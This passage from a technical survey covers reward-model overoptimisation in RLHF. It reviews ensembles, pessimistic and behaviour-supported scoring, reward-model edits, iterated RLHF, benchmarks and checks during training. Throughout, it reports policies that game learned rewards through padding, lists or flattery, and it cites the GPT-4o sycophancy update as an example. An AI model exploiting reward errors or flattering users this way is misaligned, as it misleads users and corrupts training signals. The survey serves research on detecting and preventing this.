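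The fall reappeared when the researchers used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. They suspect that inconsistent human labels produce worse reward models, which are easier to exploit. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall even with perfectly consistent labels, so inconsistency cannot be the only cause. But overoptimisation may start earlier with human labels than experiments with very consistent labels suggest.

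Gao and colleagues identify another gap, between the labels and what people want, which their method cannot measure because a gold-model experiment treats the gold score as correct by definition. One source of this gap is biases that annotators share, and a policy that exploits these biases will keep getting better ratings from the annotators. User ratings probably helped to hide this kind of failure in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

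## Ways to limit the damage from reward errors

The KL penalty discourages every move away from the starting policy, whether or not the reward model is accurate there. Other defences combine several reward models, lower the least reliable scores, correct the reward model or collect new comparisons. Researchers have tested most of these on small policies, using a gold model in place of human judges.

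### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, so that errors made by only some of them partly cancel. Suppose k models each make an error with variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error ē adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

Var(ē) = (1/k²) · [ kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² ] = σ² · [ 1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k ]

If five reward models are averaged and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, 76 per cent of the error variance of a single model remains, so the typical error shrinks by only 13 per cent. Averaging an unlimited number of such models would still leave 70 per cent of the variance.

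Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models:

mean: (1/k) Σ r̂_i
worst case: min r̂_i
uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ · (variance of the r̂_i)

Suppose the five models give one response scores of 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and 0.1, and all give a second response 1.4. The first response has the higher mean score (1.6 against 1.4). The second has the higher worst-case score (1.4 against 0.1) and, with λ = 0.5, the higher uncertainty-weighted score (1.4 against 1.31).

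Coste and colleagues trained all five models on the same gold-model labels, changing only the random starting weights of the head and the order of the data. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels. The gold score did not fall when best-of-n sampling used the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score, even with n at 12,500, but it did fall when sampling used the mean and labels were flipped. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with a quarter of them flipped. Under PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which limited the gold score.

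Random label flips contain no pattern for all five models to learn, whereas human annotators share biases that all of them can learn. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data for two of their three tasks and got less encouraging results. They pre-trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two with different pre-training disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

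Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had different pre-training than when they differed only in fine-tuning. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n sampling beat the starting policy 90 per cent of the time with an ensemble whose members had different pre-training, 87.3 per cent with one whose members shared pre-training, and 85.3 per cent with a single reward model. Pre-training several models is far more expensive than fine-tuning several copies of one, so most developers could not afford the better kind of ensemble.

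Neither kind of ensemble removed errors shared by all its members. Lists made up about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness data, but about half of the responses from a policy trained against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, while policies trained for factual consistency wrote short summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members' scores differ in borderline cases, but that all members can extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data.

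The reward models in the ensemble also need a common zero. Otherwise, the lowest score for a prompt might always come from the model that adds the lowest arbitrary constant to its scores for that prompt. A small penalty on ( r̂(x, y⁺) + r̂(x, y⁻) )² fixes this by pulling the average score of each pair of responses towards zero.

### Why disagreement misses shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no statistic computed from an ensemble's scores alone can detect an error that all its members share. Adding any function of the response to the true reward and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Five models that rightly value lists therefore produce the same scores as five that overrate them, and distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as a human check.

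If the members' constants for each prompt match, the expected variance among their scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k. Adding this to the variance of the average error gives exactly σ². With five models, the split is:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance left after averaging | Variance visible as disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.95 | 96% | 4% |

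Disagreement is therefore lowest when averaging helps least.

In one audit by Afrin and Shihab, a panel of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel. In another audit, reward models chose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Using five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the mean.

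Ensembles also multiply the computation needed for scoring. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) avoids this by training eight copies of the feed-forward layers inside one reward model and then merging them into a single set of weights. In PPO runs with a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, this generally produced higher gold scores than ensembles of four models, but the scores still declined after their peak. The reward models were weak, with accuracies of about 58 to 61 per cent on three preference tests, so it is unclear how much the method would help a more accurate one.

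### Pessimistic scoring

A pessimistic reward model gives low scores to responses that the comparisons do not clearly support. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

E[ r̂(best of n) ] − E[ r̂(reference response) ] + c · L(r̂)

L is the Bradley–Terry loss on the original comparisons, and c sets its weight. At each step, the program samples 64 responses per prompt, finds the one the reward model scores highest, and lowers its score relative to a reference response. L limits this reduction by keeping the scores consistent with the human choices, so a response can keep a high score only if the comparisons support it.

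The researchers then used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts. A language model compared its summaries with human ones:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (KL 9) | 7.2% (KL 193) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (KL 12) | 40.8% (KL 114) |

Pessimism made the KL penalty unnecessary, but its best result was only 0.6 points higher than the result from the ordinary reward with a penalty. In direct comparisons with six alternatives, the pessimistic policy's summaries won between 50.1 and 72.0 per cent of the time.

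Xu and colleagues prove their guarantee for best-of-n policies, assuming that some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of only about 3 nats, so the theory does not explain the good experimental result at 114 nats. A longer or more capable search might still find overrated responses that the fine-tuning never sampled.

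Pessimism can also take the form of a distance penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives one from the features h that the reward model computes:

penalty ∝ √( (h − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − v) )

Here v is a reference point and Σ is the covariance of the features in responses from the supervised fine-tuned model. The penalty for moving a given distance is larger in directions where those responses vary little.

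### Staying near the reward model's training data

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure how close the policy's responses are to those that people compared, instead of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Their reward model keeps its language-model output layer alongside the scalar head and learns to predict the next token in the preference dataset. A token counts as unsupported if this layer rules it out given the preceding text.

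The value critic then learns the lowest possible value for any unsupported token, while the rule for supported tokens stays the same. PPO therefore steers the policy away from unfamiliar continuations without penalising every change to the policy. The theory sets the lowest value at r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest reward, so the discount factor γ must be below the usual 1.

To check the idea, Dai and colleagues compared their reward models' choices with those of an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The choices matched for 75.9 per cent of pairs with supported responses and 58.1 per cent of pairs with unsupported ones. When they trained policies with reward models of three sizes, the gold score kept rising under their method, BSPO, while most alternatives overoptimised.

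BSPO cannot correct a reward error on familiar text. For example, if the preference data contain many long answers and the reward model overrates length, BSPO still treats long answers as fully supported. Dai and colleagues also point out that a new kind of prompt may have no supported responses.

### Advantages that keep their sign

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage.

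With a scalar head w, the advantage of response j in Dr. GRPO is

A_j = w · (h_j − h̄)

where h_j is the response's hidden state and h̄ is the group's average. Changing w by δ changes the advantage by at most ‖δ‖ · ‖h_j − h̄‖, so the smallest change that can flip the sign has length

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but one hidden state is 2 units from the average and the other is 10. Their values of Δ are 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the advantages become 0.3 and −0.5, so training now makes the more unusual response less likely.

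The same rule would turn an advantage of −0.5 at a distance of 10 into +0.5, so it can also promote an unusual response that scored below average. This may happen often, because the program sets ε so that a chosen share of each batch changes sign, and that share was 40 per cent in one set of experiments.

Ono and colleagues compared their method with several others, including AdvPO, which estimates one reward model's uncertainty from its features and training data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won against reference responses. A gold model decided the wins, except in the last column, where GPT-4.1 Nano did:

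| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

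SignCert-PO came first in three of these four settings and added almost no training time. Ono and colleagues gave the ensemble only three members and made each one smaller to keep the total size comparable, so its poor results do not contradict those of Coste and colleagues. Ono and colleagues also tuned every method for the highest win rate with the judge. A developer without a gold model could not do this, so all the figures are probably optimistic.

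SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. When the penalty was very weak, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. The method also misses confident errors. For example, if the reward model wrongly scores lists much higher than other responses, the advantage of a list keeps its sign under any small change to w.

### Correcting the reward model

Developers can also try to stop a reward model from relying on a known shortcut, such as response length. ODIN, a method from 2024, trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one that is uncorrelated with it, and discards the first before policy training. However, a score unrelated to length may undervalue useful detail. As with ArmoRM's correction for verbosity, the correlation between score and length may also return in a trained policy's responses.

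Another option is to train the reward model on pairs in which the more attractive response is wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this as an alternative to HARVE, their method for editing the model's head. They fine-tuned on the same matched pairs of sound and flawed answers that HARVE uses, adding five general preference pairs for each matched pair to preserve the model's other abilities. Across eight reward models, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of about 7 points, a third of HARVE's gain.

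HARVE's edit has an adjustable strength α:

w_new = w − α P w

P w is the part of w along the flaw directions. In the earlier example, w was (1.0, −0.2, 0.5) and the response scored 1.2. If flawed answers differed from other answers only in the third entry, an edit with α = 1 would set the third weight to zero and lower the score to 1.0. Liu and colleagues used values of α from 1.1 to 2.5, which reverse the sign of the weight, so the edited model penalises the feature.

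They also tested whether a general preference for style explained the errors. They found a style direction by comparing the hidden states of long and short good answers. Removing only that direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 0.8 points, while removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. Correcting for length or polish alone would therefore have missed most of the problem in these models.

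The edited models' accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench changed by −0.1 to +20.7 points, so the edits did not generally damage other abilities. But Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against an edited model, and HARVE removes only errors for which someone has already collected examples.

### Fresh comparisons on the current policy

Refitting the reward model addresses errors that appear only after the policy has changed. Developers sample pairs of responses from the current policy, have annotators compare them, retrain the reward model and then train the policy against the new scores. If the policy has learned to flatter, the new pairs contain flattering responses, and annotators can mark them down.

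Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. Each round used 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation.

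Retraining the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best, but the dataset grows each time, so four rounds process ten rounds' worth of data instead of four. Training on only the newest comparisons, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, used less data but gave lower gold scores. Averaging the reward models from different rounds also did worse than keeping all the data, at least with the smallest reward models.

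The starting policy also mattered. Restarting from the supervised fine-tuned model each round was the most reliable option, although it discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy's outputs had become less varied.

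A policy with little variety produces mostly uninformative comparisons. If it gives a flattering answer 99 per cent of the time and an honest one 1 per cent of the time, only about 20 of 1,000 random pairs will contain one of each, compared with about 500 if the two were equally common. The other pairs cannot directly show that people prefer honesty. Even if the reward model learns this preference, the policy must sample honest answers before training can reinforce them.

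RLHF tends to reduce the variety of a model's responses. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the KL-penalised objective exaggerates majority preferences. If 60 per cent of people prefer one of two responses, the reference model produces both equally often, and the KL penalty's weight β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces the preferred response 98 per cent of the time. A mild preference between two synonyms can therefore remove one of them almost entirely.

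Restarting from the supervised fine-tuned model avoids carrying this loss from one round to the next, but that model may already have lost much of its diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the loss at each stage of training. In one series of models, reinforcement learning with automatic checks removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Only supervised fine-tuning caused larger losses in a single stage.

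## Testing a reward model before and during training

Training a language model against a reward model can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, according to *Preference Proxy Evaluations* by Frick, Li and colleagues. Developers therefore start with cheaper tests, which can rule out a bad reward model before they train a language model against it.

### Accuracy and calibration on held-out pairs

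The cheapest test uses preference pairs that developers kept out of the reward model's training data. Ranking accuracy is the share of these N pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[ r̂(x, y⁺) > r̂(x, y⁻) ]

Measuring a reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs takes one forward pass per response and needs no new labels. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy of 75 per cent, the 95 per cent interval extends about 2.7 points either way, so a one-point lead over another reward model could easily be due to chance. The held-out pairs should have different prompts from the training pairs, because otherwise some of their responses may also be in the training data.

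Accuracy ignores how confident the reward model is. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 2 between two scores means that 88 per cent of people should prefer the higher-scoring response. A reward model is well calibrated if such predictions match what people choose. To check this, developers sort the pairs into groups by predicted probability and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

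Here n_b is the number of pairs in group b, and confidence_b is its average predicted probability. Suppose the model predicts 60 per cent for half the pairs and ranks 58 per cent of them correctly. For the other half, it predicts 90 per cent and ranks 72 per cent correctly. The calibration error is then 10 percentage points.

Uniform overconfidence is easy to correct by dividing every score by the same constant, which shrinks the gaps between scores without changing their ranking. If the reward model is right on only 80 per cent of pairs whose scores differ by 4, dividing the scores by 2.9 lowers its predicted accuracy on those pairs from 98 to 80 per cent.

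Held-out pairs can reveal failed training, overfitting or very noisy labels. They usually come from the same annotators and language models as the training pairs, so they cannot reveal a bias the annotators share or errors on unfamiliar text.

### How the main benchmarks work

Public benchmarks test reward models on data that the models' developers did not collect. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), one of the most widely used, contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70 per cent of the prompts came from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, so reward models are less likely to have already trained on them.

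In five of the domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the highest score. Guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If a reward model won each of the three comparisons 90 per cent of the time, independently, it would pass on only 73 per cent of prompts. The table gives scores for the top-ranked reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Llama 3.1, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge:

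| Domain | Prompts | What the test requires | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Spotting factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Checking constraints, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Picking the correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Preferring a refusal where one is appropriate | 96.7 | 88.1 |
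| Focus | 495 | Preferring the answer that stays on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Treating equally good answers alike | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would push a policy to give the same answer every time.

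Newer judges score highly on an easier version of the test. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) split each prompt into three pairs and left out Ties. GPT-5 scored 93.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 93.1, but even an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with no training as a judge scored 82.7. Many models still have difficulty with precise instructions. The tool-using judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) scored 55.0 on that domain, against 41.9 for the next-best model compared.

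Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts. The first contains 16,038 choices that 6,120 people made between responses from 20 language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The second contains 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses from one language model, and an automatic check determines which are correct.

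Scores on the human choices are much lower than scores on RewardBench 2. In Lai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 69.8 per cent, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro reached 62.7 per cent. Voters often disagree with each other, so no reward model could get close to 100 per cent. On the harder prompts, Frick and colleagues found that always choosing the longer response was right 59.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a reward model with 340 billion parameters. On the correctness part, the same rule was right only 46 per cent of the time.

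The benchmarks can also rank the same reward models differently. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), Starling-RM-34B scored 12.6 points lower than Eurus-RM-7b on RewardBench 2 but 3.2 points higher on PPE's human choices.

### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the gold model, and the other nine served as imperfect reward models. For each pair, the researchers measured how much of the possible gain in gold score a policy achieved when trained on the imperfect reward.

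The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Developers may see lower correlations in practice, because these reward models differed only in label noise. Even so, reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell under heavy best-of-n sampling, but with another it fell for nearly every reward model.

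Calibration error was a much worse predictor. On test sets with five responses per prompt, its correlation with the result was 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so poor calibration cannot affect it. Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty. In ordinary RLHF, inflated scores weaken that penalty, so calibration may matter more than their experiment suggests.

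Accuracy predicted PPO results best on test pairs that set one of the best responses against a middling one. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor responses worked better. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO optimising harder, which requires the reward model to distinguish between better responses. Taking the test responses from the policy itself did not consistently improve the predictions.

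Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling with 113 reward models, each selecting one of 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the scores of the responses they selected.

A high correlation across many reward models does not guarantee that the top one is good. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, proves that a correlation r across K candidates gives no guarantee about the chosen one unless

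1 − r² < 2.92 / K

With 113 reward models, r must be above about 0.987. At r = 0.87, a benchmark could in principle rank a useless reward model first, because a single large error barely changes a correlation across so many models. This is a worst case, and Viola does not estimate how likely it is.

### Reinforcement learning is harder to predict

RewardBench 2 predicted PPO results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 policy with each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. The policy started at 54.1, and DPO on the same preference data took a comparable model to 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but decent ones with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about DPO's level.

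Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO because they came from a different lineage than the model being trained. For example, results dropped when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, although both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the published weights.

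Lineage probably does not matter in every case. Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air, which is built on a GLM base model, with a reward model based on Qwen3, and its win rates still rose. Malik and colleagues did not establish why lineage matters. An unrelated reward model may make more errors on the policy's style of writing, or it may give the policy's responses nearly equal scores, and low reward variance slows training.

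Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies. They used nine reward models to choose among responses from Llama 3.1 8B, trained a copy of the model on each set of choices with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena. The best copy scored 1216 and the original model 1178, a difference that corresponds to the copy winning about 55 per cent of direct comparisons. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, but the differences were within the margin of error.

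Ranking accuracy predicted the trained policies' scores best among the measures Frick and colleagues tried on PPE's human choices. The correlation reached 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. But they tried many measures on only nine reward models, so the best correlation may be partly luck. Two reward models with almost the same accuracy on hard prompts, 62.4 and 62.1 per cent, produced policies that scored 1176 and 1204.

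A benchmark also predicts a policy's performance better when researchers judge the policy by criteria similar to the benchmark's. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that their benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench*, correlates more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than earlier benchmarks of personal preferences do. They built its test pairs from lists of what each user wanted and judged the policies with the same lists. Their result supports testing a reward model on the intended task, but it does not show that the benchmark would predict performance on other tasks.

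### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some errors do little harm to training. Shang and colleagues designed harm-aware accuracy to ignore errors on responses that the policy is likely to move away from anyway. It counts a pair as correct if

r̂(x, y⁻) < max( r̂(x, y⁺), V̄(x) )

where V̄(x) is the average learned reward of the policy's own responses to the prompt. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.3, the rejected one 0.4, and the policy averages 0.6. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy does not, because 0.4 is below the policy's average.

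If the reward model overrates what the policy already writes, V̄ rises and the formula counts more wrong rankings as correct. In the example, the preferred response also scores below average, so training could suppress a good response, and the measure does not account for this.

Shang and colleagues tested the measure with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each policy with each reward model three times using RLOO, with ArmoRM as the gold model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in gold score better than ordinary accuracy. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

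All the correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so even the best of these results is weak evidence for any single policy. The trends were similar with other prompts, another gold model and a GPT model as the judge.

### Checking the judge's reasons

Lai and colleagues report much higher correlations for a measure that also takes account of a judge's reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding and conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

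On HelpSteer3, the two judges often reached the right verdict for a poor reason. This happened in 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's. In the paper's example, a judge picks the more sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to use bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

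Lai and colleagues therefore calculated a fidelity score, the share of all pairs in which both the verdict and the reasoning match a reference. On HelpSteer3, the fidelity score's correlation with the trained policy's average test score across their reward models was 0.947, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy. The other two benchmarks gave similar results.

Much of this gap comes from a single reward model, RRM-32B. It had respectable accuracy but a very low fidelity score, and the policy trained with it collapsed, which makes it an extreme point in a sample of only seven. The other six were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and two further-trained versions of each. Among these six, fidelity still predicts better than accuracy, but by much less. Correlations recalculated from their published scores range from 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and from 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy, depending on the benchmark.

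Other differences in design could explain why accuracy was such a poor predictor of success in Shang and colleagues' tests. They used a wider range of reward models and several policies, so the match between policy and reward model varied more. They also measured success by another reward model's score, while Lai and colleagues used the average score on eight tests, including mathematics and coding. Shang and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which limit the influence of a single extreme result.

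The fidelity score also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote or compiled the reference reasoning and decided whether each judge's reasoning matched it. By this measure, 12 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had poor reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which compared critiques with those of human annotators, put the figure at 26 per cent. The fidelity score cannot rank scalar reward models, since they give no reasons.

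Fidelity is therefore a promising check for generative reward models, but the correlation of 0.947 comes from one policy and seven related judges, so it is unlikely to hold generally. Raychev and colleagues did not measure fidelity in their study of creative writing, in which more accurate judges often trained worse policies.

### Reworded, padded and adversarial tests

Developers can also change a prompt or response in a controlled way and check whether the score changes as it should. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning should leave the ranking of the responses the same, while changing the prompt to ask for a different style should change the ranking.

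Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models pick the response whose style suits the prompt, and whether their rankings stay stable when the prompt is reworded. For each task, they generated four responses in different styles, such as terse and formal or long and casual. For each response, they then wrote a prompt that made it the best choice, and two rewordings of that prompt. The best of 24 reward models picked the intended response 49.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Scalar reward models tended to combine accuracy with stable rankings across the rewordings, while generative ones tended to trade one for the other. The test would detect a reward model that prefers the same style regardless of what the user asks for.

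To test whether a reward model gives higher scores to longer responses regardless of quality, developers can add sentences that repeat what a response already states and check that the response's score does not rise. Alternatively, they can have the model compare responses of similar length, so that it cannot pick the better one by length alone.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two research reports. Most reports are 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the two in each comparison differ in length by no more than 10 per cent. The Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 picked the better report only 68.1 per cent of the time, the best result for any scalar model, while GPT-4.1 reached 91.9 per cent. Language models graded the reports before people checked the results, which may have favoured other language models as judges. Still,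 the low scalar results suggest that a high score on short answers does not carry over to long reports.

An adversarial test looks for bad responses with high scores. In a simple version, a person samples hundreds of responses from the policy and reads those that the reward model ranks highest. This would probably have caught the sentence about tornadoes in Gao and colleagues' riddle. More aggressive searches try unusual token sequences, but these can find text that no policy would generate. Finding no bad responses is only weak evidence that the reward model is reliable, because the policy generates far more responses during training than the test covers.

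### Explaining a score

Explanation tools try to identify which features of a response affect a reward model's score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to read two responses and their ranking and propose reasons for the difference in score, then tested each reason by rewriting the responses. If the proposed reason is that the higher-scoring response gives a concrete example, removing the example should lower that response's score, and adding one to the other response should raise its score.

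DPO trained the explainer to favour reasons that passed the tests in both directions. For one 8-billion-parameter reward model, 48 per cent of the best version's reasons passed both tests, compared with 36 per cent of GPT-4o's and 21 per cent of an earlier method's. For two other reward models, the best versions reached 41 and 45 per cent. Even the best versions' reasons failed at least one test more than half the time, so developers should check an explanation before relying on it. A rewrite can also accidentally change something else, such as length or tone.

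The method shows which features affect a score, but not whether they should. If confident language raises scores, for example, a person still has to decide whether the confidence is justified. He et al. used the explanations to find suspicious preferences in the reward model, added the suspect features to rejected responses, and retrained the model on the new pairs. The retrained model was harder to exploit in their tests and kept most of its general accuracy.

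### Checks while the policy trains

Tests before training use responses that already exist, while the policy keeps producing new kinds of text. Developers can follow these changes with several checks, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL and length curves | Sudden drift, padding, very short answers | Errors that leave both curves looking normal |
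| A second reward model, held back from training | Errors that only the training reward model makes | Errors that both make |
| Regular tests of other abilities | Losses in mathematics, coding or following instructions | Flattery, poor tone, repetitive style |
| Fresh human comparisons | Any decline that annotators notice | Biases they share and mistakes they cannot detect |
| A full trial run | A poor match between policy, reward model and prompts | Problems that appear only in larger or longer runs |

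The training program usually calculates the KL divergence anyway, and counting tokens takes almost no compute. A sudden change in either measure is a reason for developers to read some responses, though neither shows whether the policy is improving. The learned reward is poor evidence of progress, since it also rose steadily in the run that collapsed under RRM-32B. Checks on the value critic can explain noisy updates, but they do not test whether the reward is right.

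A second reward model is useful only if the policy never trains on its scores. If the training reward keeps rising while the second model's score falls, the policy is probably exploiting errors that the two models do not share. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) used this arrangement, training a 1-billion-parameter policy against a 3-billion-parameter reward model while a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model scored the policy's responses to 500 held-out prompts. As with ensembles, the second model should preferably have different pre-training and different preference data.

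During training, developers can ask people to compare the current policy's responses with an earlier version's to see whether the policy is still improving. They can also ask people to compare pairs of the current policy's responses and check whether the reward model still ranks them the same way. If it does but the policy has stopped improving, the problem may be low reward variance or the training settings. If the reward model's accuracy has fallen, developers need to correct or retrain it.

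With 400 comparisons between two versions, the 95 per cent interval for the win rate extends about 5 percentage points either way. This is precise enough to detect a large decline but not to find the exact peak. Better ratings also do not rule out flattery, as the GPT-4o update showed.

Of these checks, only a full trial run tests the policy, reward model, prompts and algorithm together before the final run. Chang and colleagues discovered the damage from unfiltered prompts through such a trial. A trial with a smaller policy takes less compute, but its results may not hold for the larger one, because the best reward model depends on the policy.
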